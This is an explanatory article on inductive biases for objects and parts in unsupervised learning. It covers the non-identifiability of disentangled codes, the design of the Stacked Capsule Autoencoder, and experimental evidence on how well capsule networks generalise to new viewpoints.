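# Built-in biases for objects and parts in unsupervised learning, and what they mean for generalisation

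## What an inductive bias is, and why learning without labels needs one

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. In machine learning the learner is usually an artificial neural network, a program with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. For any finite set of examples, many settings of the weights fit equally well but give different outputs for cases outside the set, so something other than the examples has to determine which setting the learner ends up with. Mitchell gave the usual definition in 1980, and Gordon and DesJardins quote it in their 1995 survey of the subject: bias is any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any bias could do little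 more than repeat its examples.

Some researchers have built into vision networks a bias towards representing images as objects made of parts. Capsule networks reserve a group of units for each object or part. Slot-based networks keep a set of interchangeable vectors, each meant for one object. Many of these networks learn from images without labels for their contents, which is called unsupervised learning. Their designers hope the bias will help the networks handle viewpoints and combinations of objects that are missing from the training images.

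### Where a bias comes from

The best-known example of an inductive bias is in a network's architecture, the layout of its units and connections. A layer that turns a 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale image into another 28 by 28 grid of numbers has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights if every output number depends on every pixel through its own weight. A convolutional layer computes each output number from a small patch, say three by three pixels, and uses the same nine weights at every position. The larger layer can fit anything the convolutional layer can, because it could compute the same outputs with the nine weights copied into the right places and zeros everywhere else.

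The two layers behave differently on new images. Suppose every training image has a handwritten digit in its left half and black pixels, with the value zero, in its right half. In the larger layer, the weights attached to the right half always multiply zero, so training never changes them, and the response to a digit on the right depends on their initial values. The convolutional layer shares its weights across positions, so it applies on the right what it learned on the left. This sharing amounts to an assumption that a pen stroke is the same stroke wherever it appears.

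The training objective, the quantity that training minimises, is another source of bias. It often adds a penalty to the error, for instance on large weights, so among networks with equally low error, the one with the smallest penalty scores best.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, also biases learning towards some solutions, even when nobody intended it to. Suppose training has to find two weights whose sum is 2. Every pair on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here means changing both by the same amount. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), and from (1, 0) it reaches (1.5, 0.5). Real networks start from random values, so the result also depends on the random seed.

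Training data can also be a source of inductive bias. Strictly, the examples determine which solutions fit, and bias is whatever decides among those solutions. But a designer can choose examples that carry an assumption. For instance, someone who wants a network to ignore position can add shifted copies of every training image instead of changing the architecture. What a network has already learned from one collection of images also acts as a bias in its next round of training, because it favours some solutions over others that fit the new images equally well.

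### Codes for images

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a code, which is a short list of numbers. Given a photograph of a red mug on a table, it might reduce 100,000 pixels to ten numbers. A decoder is a network that reconstructs the image from those ten numbers. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. It needs no labels because the correct output is the input image itself. A latent is a number or vector in the code. With luck, one latent tracks the mug's distance from the left edge of the image and another tracks its colour. Researchers call a code disentangled when it has one latent for each thing that varies.

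The pose of an object or part is its position, orientation, scale and shear relative to a frame of reference. When a mug slides across a table, its pose relative to the camera changes, but its handle's pose relative to the mug stays the same.

A representation is equivariant to a change in the input if it changes correspondingly, and invariant if it stays the same. When the mug slides five centimetres to the right, a latent for its position should shift accordingly (equivariance) and a latent for its colour should not change (invariance). The convolutional layer above is equivariant because moving the digit four pixels also moves the grid of responses four pixels, apart from effects at the edges.

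An image is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different range or mix of cases than the training data, such as a photograph of the mug upside down when the training images show only upright mugs. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling unseen combinations of familiar elements. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue spheres would need to handle a blue cube correctly.

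### Two codes for the same images

An autoencoder learns from images alone, but images alone do not determine which latents it should learn. An example with two latents and a rotation is enough to show this.

Imagine a program that draws pictures of a disc on a dark background. For each picture it picks two numbers, z₁ and z₂, independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number z₁ sets how far right of centre the disc lies, and z₂ sets its brightness. A decoder g turns the pair into the picture, x = g(z₁, z₂). Now turn the plane of latents by 45 degrees:

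u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new latent has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). This also follows geometrically, because the joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation does not change that distance.

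Next, build a second decoder that undoes the rotation before it draws:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2)

The two arguments on the right equal z₁ and z₂, so g′ produces the same picture as g. Given independent standard normal inputs, both decoders produce the same pictures equally often. Running the first encoder and then rotating its output gives an encoder for the second code. The reconstructions then match pixel for pixel, so any score computed from the images and their reconstructions is the same for both codes.

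The codes are nevertheless quite different to use. Raising z₁ by 1 moves the disc right. Raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ by about 0.71 and lowers z₂ by the same amount, so the disc moves right and darkens. The pictures give no grounds for calling the first code the natural one, although most people would.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and there are too few covariances to determine the decoder. With two latents and two measured quantities, a linear decoder has four coefficients, but the data supply only two variances and one covariance, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined.

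The difficulty remains without a decoder. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, study networks that learn by predicting the code of one observation from the code of a related one, with no reconstruction. If the latents of the world are Gaussian, this training recovers them only up to a rotation. They give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent mixes the two positions, changing it moves both, even though the mixed code predicts the scene as well as an unmixed one.

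### Beyond the bell curve

For linear decoders, this problem is due to the Gaussian distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. The 45-degree turn makes that square a diamond, and u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent, because an extreme value of u₁ forces u₂ close to zero. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, uses this difference between Gaussian and non-Gaussian variables. Sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so these methods look for the least Gaussian combinations. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) identifies Gaussian sources as the one important exception to the classical theory of what such methods recover.

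This does not work with nonlinear decoders. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the function that turns latents into data, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent latents. The basic construction is older; Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to Darmois in 1952. For example, children's ages and heights are dependent, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age is independent of age. Any two variables can be made independent in this way, by replacing the second with its percentile given the first. One could equally start with some mixture of age and height and take percentiles given that mixture, so independence cannot show that age was the right variable to start from.

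Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the result to neural networks by reducing every case to the rotated disc. They convert each latent to its percentile, then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. They rotate these values with a matrix that has no zero entries, then reverse the two conversions. The new latents have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but changing any one old latent changes all the new ones. Infinitely many matrices work, so there are infinitely many such codes.

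Their theorem assumes that there are at least two latents and that the latents are independent (Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent latents but did not prove it). It also assumes that the learner gets only images, each drawn separately, with no labels or order in time, and that the decoder may be any function. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data would not help. The 1999 finding is still a starting point for current theory, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) cites it as well known.

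### What trained networks do

Even though the proof shows that images alone cannot determine which code is the natural one, a real network's architecture and optimiser might still lead it to that code every time. Locatello and colleagues tested this on variational autoencoders, which add noise to the code and a penalty that pulls the code towards independent standard normal latents. They compared six versions of the objective, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets of simple images. All 12,600 networks had the same convolutional architecture and optimiser, so the comparison isolates the bias from the objective.

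The choice of objective accounted for only 37% of the variance in how disentangled the codes were, averaged over data sets and measures. Objective and strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed for the rest. Picking out the good networks without labels did not work either. Settings that did well on one data set matched or beat a random choice on another, under the same measure, in only 59.3% of trials. More disentangled codes also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 networks on eight data sets. These are old results on small images, and none of the six objectives contained an assumption about objects. Still, they are evidence against the hope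 that a mild general preference for independent latents is enough to learn disentangled codes without labels.

### What a restricted decoder can repair

A designer can change the free choice of decoder more directly than the theorem's other conditions. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, the annotated list of his work, that the 1999 paper already proposed a solvable version of the problem with a strongly restricted decoder. A restriction is useful only if the original decoder meets it and the rotated one breaks it. Requiring a linear decoder doesn't help with Gaussian latents, because a linear decoder combined with a rotation is still linear.

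Zheng and colleagues place such a restriction on which observed variables each latent affects. Suppose one latent affects three pixels and another affects three different pixels, which makes six dependencies. After the 45-degree rotation, each latent affects all six pixels, which makes twelve, so a rule that prefers fewer dependencies selects the original code. They prove that, for a code already correct up to rotation, the rule works if no two latents affect exactly the same variables and a technical condition excluding coincidental cancellations also holds. The disc would fail the first condition, because its position and brightness both affect every pixel it can reach. Two objects that keep to separate regions of the image would meet it, which suggests why objects are attractive to build in.

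Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a different restriction, requiring that small changes to different latents alter the image in perpendicular directions. They prove that independent latents can then be recovered, up to reordering and rescaling each latent, if at most one is Gaussian. They present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Their result does not seem to contradict the impossibility theorem, however, because the theorem concerns arbitrary decoders and theirs are restricted. The disc has two Gaussian latents, so their guarantee for independent latents does not cover it.

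The missing information can also come from the data. In video, independent latents must be independent of one another across time as well as within each frame. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these extra constraints can be enough to recover the latents, given suitable variation over time.

A restriction can make the answer unique without making it correct. Locatello and colleagues argue that the model needs a bias to single out a set of solutions, and that the data must have a structure for which those solutions are the true ones. For example, if a decoder composes images out of objects, any structure it finds in images of smoke will consist of objects, even though smoke doesn't divide naturally into them.

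The theorem also doesn't cover how well either code would work on images unlike those in training. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a network with objects and parts built in learns the structure its designers intended or reproduces its images some other way. If it does learn that structure, two questions remain: whether it copes better with new viewpoints and new combinations, and whether an ordinary network could have learned the same structure from its data.

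## How a capsule autoencoder builds object geometry into its decoder

The parts of a rigid object, such as a mug's handle, keep the same poses relative to the object when the viewpoint changes. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist behind capsule networks, concluded from this that a vision network should store the arrangement of an object's parts in its weights, which stay fixed after training. It should represent the object's pose relative to the viewer in its activations, which it recomputes for each image. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) built this rule into the decoder of an autoencoder so that a network could learn parts and objects from unlabelled images.

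### Shape in the weights, viewpoint in the activations

Computer graphics already works this way. A graphics program stores a car as a body with four wheels, along with a matrix (a small table of numbers) for each wheel's pose relative to the car. To show the car from another angle, the program changes only the matrix for the car's pose relative to the camera, and multiplies it by each wheel matrix. Hinton (2013), in *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, argued that vision should do the reverse and recover such matrices from the picture. He hoped this would allow extrapolation to new viewpoints. The pictures of a rigid shape from all viewpoints form a complicated curved set in terms of pixel values but a linear one in terms of pose matrices, and a linear rule learned from some viewpoints can extend to very different ones.

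Convolutional networks share weights across positions, but not across orientations or sizes. A designer could copy every feature detector at, say, twelve orientations and five sizes, but each detector would then need sixty grids of responses instead of one. Kosiorek and colleagues consider this too cumbersome. Many convolutional networks also discard exact positions on purpose, for instance by keeping only the strongest response in each small region. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, objected that such a network cannot compute precise spatial relationships, like the one between nose and mouth that helps tell faces apart.

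A capsule outputs the probability that its object or part is present, and its pose. The probability should be invariant, staying the same as the object or part moves, while the pose should be equivariant, changing with the movement. If one capsule has found a mouth, multiplying the mouth's pose by a learned mouth-to-face matrix predicts the face's pose. A capsule that has found a nose gives a second prediction in the same way. If the predictions match, there is a face. The predictions do not match if someone has cut up the photograph and rearranged the features. Tilting the head changes the poses of the mouth, nose and face, but the learned matrices stay the same.

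Getting poses from pixels was the hard part, and the 2011 network was trained with extra information that helped. It received an image and the shift, in pixels, between that image and a second one, and had to produce the second image. It added the shift to each capsule's position outputs before drawing, so the drawing came out right only if those outputs behaved like positions. The Stacked Capsule Autoencoder receives only the image, so whatever leads it to represent poses must come from the way its decoder draws.

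### Pasting parts into the image

The network consists of two stacked autoencoders. The lower one represents the image as parts, and the upper one represents those parts as objects.

The lower encoder, a convolutional network written h_enc, takes the image y and computes three things for each of M part capsules:

(xₘ, dₘ, zₘ) for m = 1, …, M, from h_enc(y)

Here xₘ is the pose of part m, and dₘ is its presence, a number between 0 and 1. A small network computes the part's colour, γₘ, from zₘ, a list of further features. The pose has six numbers because it takes six to describe an affine transformation in two dimensions (any combination of shift, rotation, scaling and shear). For handwritten digits, Kosiorek and colleagues used 24 part capsules.

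The lower decoder has a learned template Tₘ for each part and a mask αₘ that gives the opacity of each pixel in the template. The templates are weights, so they are the same for every image. For digits, they are 11 by 11 pixels and come to look like pen strokes. The decoder shifts, rotates, scales and shears each template and its mask according to xₘ, then builds the image from the results, T̂ₘ and α̂ₘ.

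Several templates can cover the same pixel. At pixel i, part m gets the weight

wₘᵢ = dₘ α̂ₘᵢ / Σₙ dₙ α̂ₙᵢ

where n runs over all the part capsules. The probability of the whole image is then

p(y) = ∏ᵢ Σₘ wₘᵢ N(yᵢ | γₘ T̂ₘᵢ, σ)

The product runs over all pixels, yᵢ is the value of pixel i in the real image, and N(v | μ, σ) is the height at v of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here σ is the same for every pixel. Such a weighted sum of normal distributions is a Gaussian mixture.

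Suppose two templates cover the same pixel. The first part has presence 0.9 and opacity 0.8 there, and the second has presence 0.6 and opacity 0.3. Multiplying presence by opacity gives 0.72 and 0.18, which normalise to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the pixel is white in the real image, its probability is high as long as the first template is white there, almost regardless of the second. Training raises p(y), which the model can achieve by learning useful strokes and placing them correctly.

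Hinton's 2013 lecture already described a simpler decoder of this type, by Navdeep Jaitly and Tijmen Tieleman, whose templates could move and change brightness but not rotate. A neural network could draw far more varied parts than fixed templates can, but Smith, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Capsule Networks*, built a close relative of the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder and explained why they kept the templates. A flexible network could draw a turned stroke without changing the pose, so nothing would determine whether the pose or the network represented the rotation. The rotated code for the disc raised the same problem. With fixed templates, the decoder can turn a stroke only by changing its pose, unless a second template already looks like the turned stroke.

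### Grouping parts into objects

The upper encoder, h_caps, receives the poses, presences, features and templates of the parts. Their order carries no meaning, so Kosiorek and colleagues chose a Set Transformer, a network that takes a set of vectors in any order and updates each one with a weighted mixture of the others. It uses the presences dₘ to give absent parts little weight. Its output is K object capsules, again 24 for digits:

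(OVₖ, cₖ, aₖ) for k = 1, …, K, from h_caps(x, d, z, T)

The object-viewer matrix OVₖ is the pose of object k relative to the viewer, cₖ is a list of the object's features, and aₖ is its presence, between 0 and 1.

The upper decoder turns each object back into parts. For object k, a small network hₖ computes

(OPₖₘ, aₖₘ, λₖₘ) for m = 1, …, M, from hₖ(cₖ)

The object-part matrix OPₖₘ is the pose of part m relative to object k. The number aₖₘ is the probability that object k, if present, has part m, and λₖₘ is a standard deviation, which sets how far the part may stray from its predicted pose. One multiplication gives that prediction:

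Vₖₘ = OVₖ OPₖₘ

Every object capsule makes one prediction for every part. The decoder combines the predictions for a part into a Gaussian mixture, much as it combined overlapping templates:

p(x, d) = ∏ₘ [ Σₖ ρₖₘ N(xₘ | μₖₘ, λₖₘ) ]^dₘ

ρₖₘ = aₖ aₖₘ / Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here μₖₘ is the predicted pose Vₖₘ written as a list of numbers, and i and j run over all objects and all parts, respectively. The exponent dₘ is 0 for an absent part, which makes that part's term 1 and so removes it from the calculation.

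Suppose a part lies at (3, 2). One object predicts it at (3, 2) and another at (3, 4), with equal weights and a standard deviation of 1. At the part's position, the heights of the two normal distributions are in the ratio 1 to exp(−2²/2), or about 1 to 0.135, so the first object accounts for about 88% of the part's probability. Each part is assigned to the object with the largest share.

Training maximises log p(y) + log p(x, d), with penalties that favour using few object capsules per image. Kosiorek and colleagues also stop the upper autoencoder's error from directly changing the part poses it receives. Otherwise training could lower that error by making the poses easy to predict instead of correct, for example by giving every part the same pose.

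Earlier capsule networks predicted objects from their parts, and needed repeated rounds of a procedure called routing to settle which object each part belonged to. Predicting parts from objects makes those rounds unnecessary and allows parts to be simpler than objects. For example, the pose of a square determines where each of its dots should be, but a single dot has a position and no orientation, so it cannot be used to work out how the square is turned.

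### A square in several poses

Kosiorek and colleagues also built a version of the upper autoencoder for dots instead of images. The dots are the corners of squares and triangles, and each object-part relationship (OP) is just a shift within the object's frame of reference. This version is simple enough to work through by hand.

If a part lies one unit to the right of its object's centre, OP is a shift of (1, 0). Rotating the object by 90 degrees anticlockwise takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and then moving the object by (3, 1) puts the part at (3, 2). Multiplying the matrices below gives the same result in one step. In each matrix, the last column holds the shift, the upper left block of four numbers holds rotation, scale and shear, and the bottom row never changes.

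```
     OV                OP            V = OV × OP
0   −1    3       1    0    1       0   −1    3
1    0    1       0    1    0       1    0    2
0    0    1       0    0    1       0    0    1
```

The last column of V contains the position (3, 2). The upper left block shows that the part has also turned by 90 degrees, which would matter if it were a pen stroke instead of a dot.

A square of side 2 has four such parts, one at each corner. The table lists their fixed offsets from the centre and their positions in the image for three choices of OV.

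| Offset in the square (OP) | Turned 90°, moved by (3, 1) | Turned 90°, moved by (5, 1) | Turned 90°, doubled in size, moved by (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (1, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | (5, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (4, 2) | (6, 2) | (5, 3) |

Changing one number in OV from 3 to 5 moves all four corners two units to the right. No choice of OV can move only one corner.

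A decoder that predicts each corner independently needs eight numbers, two for each corner. If the offsets are known, OV needs six, or four if the decoder allows only shifts, rotations and changes of overall size. The difference grows with the number of parts. For an object with ten parts, each with a six-number pose, independent predictions need sixty numbers, while OV still needs six.

Using fewer numbers also limits the shapes the decoder can draw. The free decoder can draw any four-sided figure. Affine transformations can turn a square only into parallelograms, and without shear or uneven scaling the result is always a square. Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2022), in *Inference and Learning for Generative Capsule Models*, point out that in that case two known corners are enough to work out the pose. The other two then serve as a check, because the pose determines where they must be.

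Kosiorek and colleagues trained a free decoder for comparison, and it was much worse at sorting the dots into shapes. In principle, a free decoder could learn to draw only squares in the poses it saw during training, but nothing would ensure that the corners still formed a square in other poses.

### What is fixed in advance and what is learned

Kosiorek and colleagues hard-wired four assumptions about images:

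- Changes of pose are affine. This suits a flat shape that someone slides, turns or stretches. It does not suit a mug that turns about its vertical axis until the handle disappears behind it, because no affine transformation of the first picture gives the second.
- Each part has a fixed template. Its colour can change from image to image, but a curved stroke cannot straighten. Kosiorek and colleagues suspect that this is too restrictive for photographs.
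- Each part belongs to at most one object. If two squares touch at a corner and share a dot there, the dot counts towards one of them.
- Each part capsule appears at most once in an image. A face with two identical eyes therefore needs two eye capsules. The lower encoder also reflects this assumption. For every part it computes a candidate pose at each place in the image, scores the places, and takes an average weighted by the scores, which makes sense only if the part is in one place.

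The last restriction comes from the design of capsules. Hinton and colleagues had already noted in 2011 that a capsule can hold only one pose, so it cannot describe two instances of the same thing at once. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), which looks back on this line of work, lists this restriction as a problem with earlier capsule networks.

The assumption of one parent per part is a weak constraint, because the mixture chooses each part's parent separately. Nazabal and colleagues describe how a person might reason that if one dot is a corner of the square, another dot must belong to something else. They doubt that a single pass through an encoder can do this. In the version for dots, two dots can even be matched to the same predicted corner. This can't happen in the version for images, because every part has its own template and each object makes exactly one prediction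 for it.

The designer chooses the two levels and the number of capsules in each, and training determines most of the rest. This includes the weights of both encoders, the templates, which parts an object usually has (such as the strokes that make up a 4), how those parts are arranged and how much they vary.

The object-part matrices are fixed only approximately. Each OP is the sum of a constant matrix, which training finds, and a correction that depends on the object's features cₖ, so that a handwritten 4 can be a little wider or more open than average. A penalty keeps the correction small. Some such limit is necessary, because for any invertible matrix A

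(OV A)(A⁻¹ OP) = OV OP

so the same predictions can come from different pairs of matrices. If A is the same for all images, the difference is harmless. It only changes which way up the object counts as upright. If A could vary from image to image, however, a change of viewpoint could end up in OP, and OV would no longer be a reliable record of the object's pose.

The penalty does not always preserve the shape. Nazabal and colleagues trained the version for dots, and in one scene they show, it fitted an irregular four-sided figure to a group of dots. No affine transformation turns a square into such a figure, so the model cannot have used the offsets of a fixed square there.

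### Why an unusual viewpoint can still defeat the network

The decoder is equivariant by design. Let G be any affine transformation, such as a turn by 180 degrees. Replacing OVₖ by G OVₖ changes every prediction to

G OVₖ OPₖₘ = G Vₖₘ

so all the parts turn together. A decoder trained only on upright digits can therefore draw them upside down, if it receives the right OV.

The encoder has to output that OV, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. For an upside-down digit, its output would have to be G times its output for the upright one. Kosiorek and colleagues use standard networks for both encoders, without building in this rule. The outputs of the convolutional layers shift when the image shifts, but they don't rotate or change size with it.

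Reconstruction pushes the encoder towards equivariance within the range of the training images. If the digits lean by up to 15 degrees to either side, the poses have to follow the lean, or the strokes will land in the wrong places. Training never requires the encoder to handle a digit turned by 120 degrees, so its output for one is largely a matter of chance. The network can therefore fail on an object that its decoder would have drawn correctly given the right poses.

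Hinton had identified this difficulty in his 2013 lecture. He showed a toy example in which every shape consisted of five ellipses. A model given the ellipses' poses directly could produce the shapes well outside the range of its training examples. He then said that getting from pixels to the poses of the first parts without labels was "a big problem".

People have a similar weakness. Hinton asked his audience to imagine a wire cube standing on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the other corners. The six remaining corners form two triangles, one at a third of the height and one at two thirds. People find this task very hard, although they know what a cube looks like. Hinton concludes that human vision also ties a shape to a familiar frame of reference.

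Smith and colleagues tested how much the encoder and decoder of their capsule autoencoder each contributed to its errors on rotated digits. They trained it on ordinary handwritten digits and then gave it a 2 rotated by various angles. The encoder worked for small rotations, but the reconstructions failed at some of the larger ones. They then kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the latents for each image by gradient descent, starting from the encoder's output. The reconstructions improved markedly. This showed that the decoder could already draw the rotated digit better when given better latents, so much of the failure lay in the encoder.

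The example is a single digit, judged by eye. When Smith and colleagues used the same adjustment before classifying digits, accuracy rose by only about 0.5%. The adjustment is also slow, because a thousand steps take about a thousand times as long as one pass through the encoder.

Nazabal and colleagues found a way to detect shapes made of dots without a trained encoder. Their search picks two dots, assumes they are two particular corners of a known shape, solves for the shape's pose and checks whether other dots lie where the remaining corners should be. Because it tries every pair, the shape's orientation makes no difference. In scenes without noise, it found every square and triangle. But the search must be given the shapes and the parts, both of which a capsule autoencoder has to learn from pixels.

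## Whether capsule networks learn the parts and wholes they were designed for

A capsule autoencoder can reconstruct an image accurately without dividing it into the parts and objects its designers intended. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the right ones, and a better test needs scenes whose true structure the experimenters know. The simplest such scenes consist of dots, so the network doesn't have to find parts in pixels. Kosiorek and colleagues used them to compare their geometric decoder with one that had no built-in geometry.

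### Sorting dots into squares and triangles

Each scene had up to eleven dots, the corners of at most two squares and one triangle. A program included each shape with a probability of one half and gave it a random position, size and orientation. The network received the coordinates of the dots and learned to reproduce them, without information about which dots belonged together. Kosiorek and colleagues then assigned each dot to the object capsule that gave it the highest probability, and counted the dots that ended up in the wrong group.

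The capsule decoder's error was consistently below 4%, and 2.8% at best. The free decoder, which predicts each corner independently, had an error of 26% at best, with the same encoder and an equally large search for good training settings.

Geometry may not account for the whole difference. The capsule decoder needed an extra term in its training objective that favours solutions where every active capsule accounts for at least two dots. Without this term, its error was about 10%. Kosiorek and colleagues do not say whether they trained the free decoder with the same term. If they did, the entire tenfold improvement they report comes from geometry. If they didn't, geometry alone cut the error from 26% to about 10%, and the extra term then cut it by a similar factor, to below 4%.

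The network also had exactly three object capsules, one for each shape that could appear, and each could predict four dots. It had to learn the shapes, but not how many there might be. The training and test scenes came from the same program, so the experiment shows that geometry helps a network group familiar shapes, but does not test unfamiliar viewpoints.

### A method that knows the shapes

Nazabal and colleagues retrained the dot version and scored it more strictly, counting extra dots as errors. By this measure, the network placed 82.8% of dots correctly but reproduced only 36.5% of scenes completely. In one scene it grouped the dots correctly but drew one of the squares as a triangle, so a network can sort dots well without having learned what a square is.

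They argue that a capsule model should start from a description of how objects produce their parts, and derive its procedure for grouping parts from that description. Their own procedure replaces the trained encoder with a calculation that starts from a random guess about which dot is which corner. It works out the pose of each shape from the guess, uses the poses to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the result stops changing.

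The procedure also requires each corner to account for only one dot. Suppose dot A scores 0.6 for corner 1 and 0.4 for corner 2, while dot B scores 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary mixture model treats the dots separately and assigns both to corner 1. Nazabal and colleagues arrange the scores in a table and rescale its rows and columns in turn until every row and column sums to 1. Dot B then belongs to corner 1 with probability 0.71, and dot A belongs to corner 2 with the same probability.

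The table gives the percentage of scenes that each method reproduced completely. The noise moves the corners at random, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the square's side. The exhaustive search tries every pair of dots as two corners of a known shape.

| Method | Receives the true shapes | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule autoencoder | No | 36.5% | 3.3% |
| Repeated guessing, ordinary mixture | Yes | 17.9% | 13.2% |
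| Repeated guessing, one dot per corner | Yes | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Exhaustive search | Yes | 100% | 84.3% |

Comparing the autoencoder with the last two rows would be unfair, because it had to learn the shapes from mixed scenes. But the two versions of repeated guessing both received the true shapes and differ only in the matching rule. Preventing two dots from matching the same corner raised the success rate from 17.9% to 66.4%, so knowing the right shapes is not enough without that restriction.

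Nazabal and colleagues' method can also learn a shape it isn't given in advance from 64 noisy examples, but each example must contain only that shape. The autoencoder trained on 300,000 batches of 128 scenes and had to separate the shapes itself.

### Digits, house numbers and photographs

For images, the network must find the parts as well as group them. Kosiorek and colleagues had no record of the true parts in their images, so they tested whether the object capsules indicated what each image showed. After training the network without labels, they sorted the images into ten clusters by which object capsules were present. They then matched the clusters to the ten classes in the way that gave the fewest errors.

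Accuracy was 98.7% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 55.3% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 25.0% on CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). In 2019, the first two figures matched the best results achieved without labels. On CIFAR10, guessing would give 10%, a plain autoencoder reached 31.4%, and the best competing method reached 57.6%. Kosiorek and colleagues blame the fixed templates and the network's inability to represent backgrounds. They had already simplified the task for SVHN and CIFAR10 by training the network to reproduce only the edges in each image.

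The figure for digits depends on the version of the data. Kosiorek and colleagues report the same 98.7% in later comparisons for digits shifted around a larger 40 by 40 pixel image. On ordinary digits, the same design averaged 95.3% and varied much more from run to run. Labels also indirectly influenced the results, because the team chose the training settings by measuring how well a classifier trained on the capsule presences classified labelled images.

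High accuracy on this test means that the object capsules distinguish between kinds of digits, but not that the network has found the right strokes or that it still represents a stroke as the same one when the digit is rotated. A capsule that is active for every 4 would score well even if its parts changed from one image to the next.

### What the sparsity loss assumes

Without extra penalties, the network tended to use either all its capsules or the same few for every image, and neither solution separates the digits. Kosiorek and colleagues therefore added penalties, called sparsity losses, that favour using a few capsules per image and different ones for different images.

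The most important of these penalties, the prior sparsity loss, works on a batch of B images. Let p(b, k) be the presence of object capsule k in image b multiplied by the highest probability it gives to any of its parts. With K object capsules and C classes, the loss is

L = (1/B) Σ_b (Σ_k p(b, k) − K/C)² + (1/K) Σ_k (Σ_b p(b, k) − B/C)²

For the digits, K is 24, C is 10 and B is 128. The first term is smallest when the presences in each image add up to 24/10 = 2.4 capsules. The second term is smallest when each capsule's presences add up to 128/10 = 12.8 images in the batch.

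These targets come from three assumptions that Kosiorek and colleagues state: the designer knows the number of classes, each class is equally common, and each image contains one object. If an image showed two different digits, the network would need about 4.8 capsules to describe both, twice the target. If 30% of the images were 1s, the capsules for 1s would need to be active in about 38 images per batch, three times the target. MNIST satisfies all three almost exactly, but a collection of street scenes would not.

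The prior sparsity loss therefore produces much of the class structure that the clustering test measures. It favours a code in which each class has its own small group of capsules, and it uses the correct number of classes. Without this loss, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 95.3% to 72.4%, even though the geometry of the decoder was the same.

### Slightly transformed digits

Capsules were designed to handle new viewpoints. Kosiorek and colleagues tested this by training their network on digits that were only shifted, then testing it on affNIST, whose digits are also rotated, stretched and sheared. Accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 90.1% for an earlier capsule network that also learned without labels.

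AffNIST is a mild test because its rotations are at most 20 degrees. Handwriting leans by different amounts, so the training digits already cover part of this range. Nazabal and colleagues make the same point about capsule research in general. They note, however, that a 2018 capsule network by Hinton and colleagues was tested on much larger changes of viewpoint, in photographs of toys, and beat a convolutional network. It still did worse on new viewpoints than on familiar ones.

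Kosiorek and colleagues also removed or replaced components of the network one at a time. Each number is an average over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Version of the network | Shifted digits | Transformed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98.7% (0.4) | 92.2% (0.6) |
| No sparsity losses | 82.0% (5.5) | 59.0% (5.7) |
| Plain network in place of the Set Transformer | 36.3% (3.7) | 25.3% (3.7) |
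| Objects cannot deform | 87.2% (18.5) | 79.0% (22.4) |
| Poses limited to shifts, rotations and changes of overall size | 95.9% (1.6) | 88.9% (1.6) |
| Plain average over positions when finding parts | 97.8% (1.0) | 81.6% (1.7) |

A low figure in the last column can mean that a network hardly learned the task, rather than that it generalised poorly. When a plain network replaced the Set Transformer, which groups the parts into objects, accuracy was only 36.3% even on the kind of digits used in training. The last row is more informative about viewpoints. Replacing the score-weighted average over positions with a plain average lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on shifted digits but by more than ten on transformed ones. The way the encoder finds parts therefore affects generalisation, even with the decoder unchanged.

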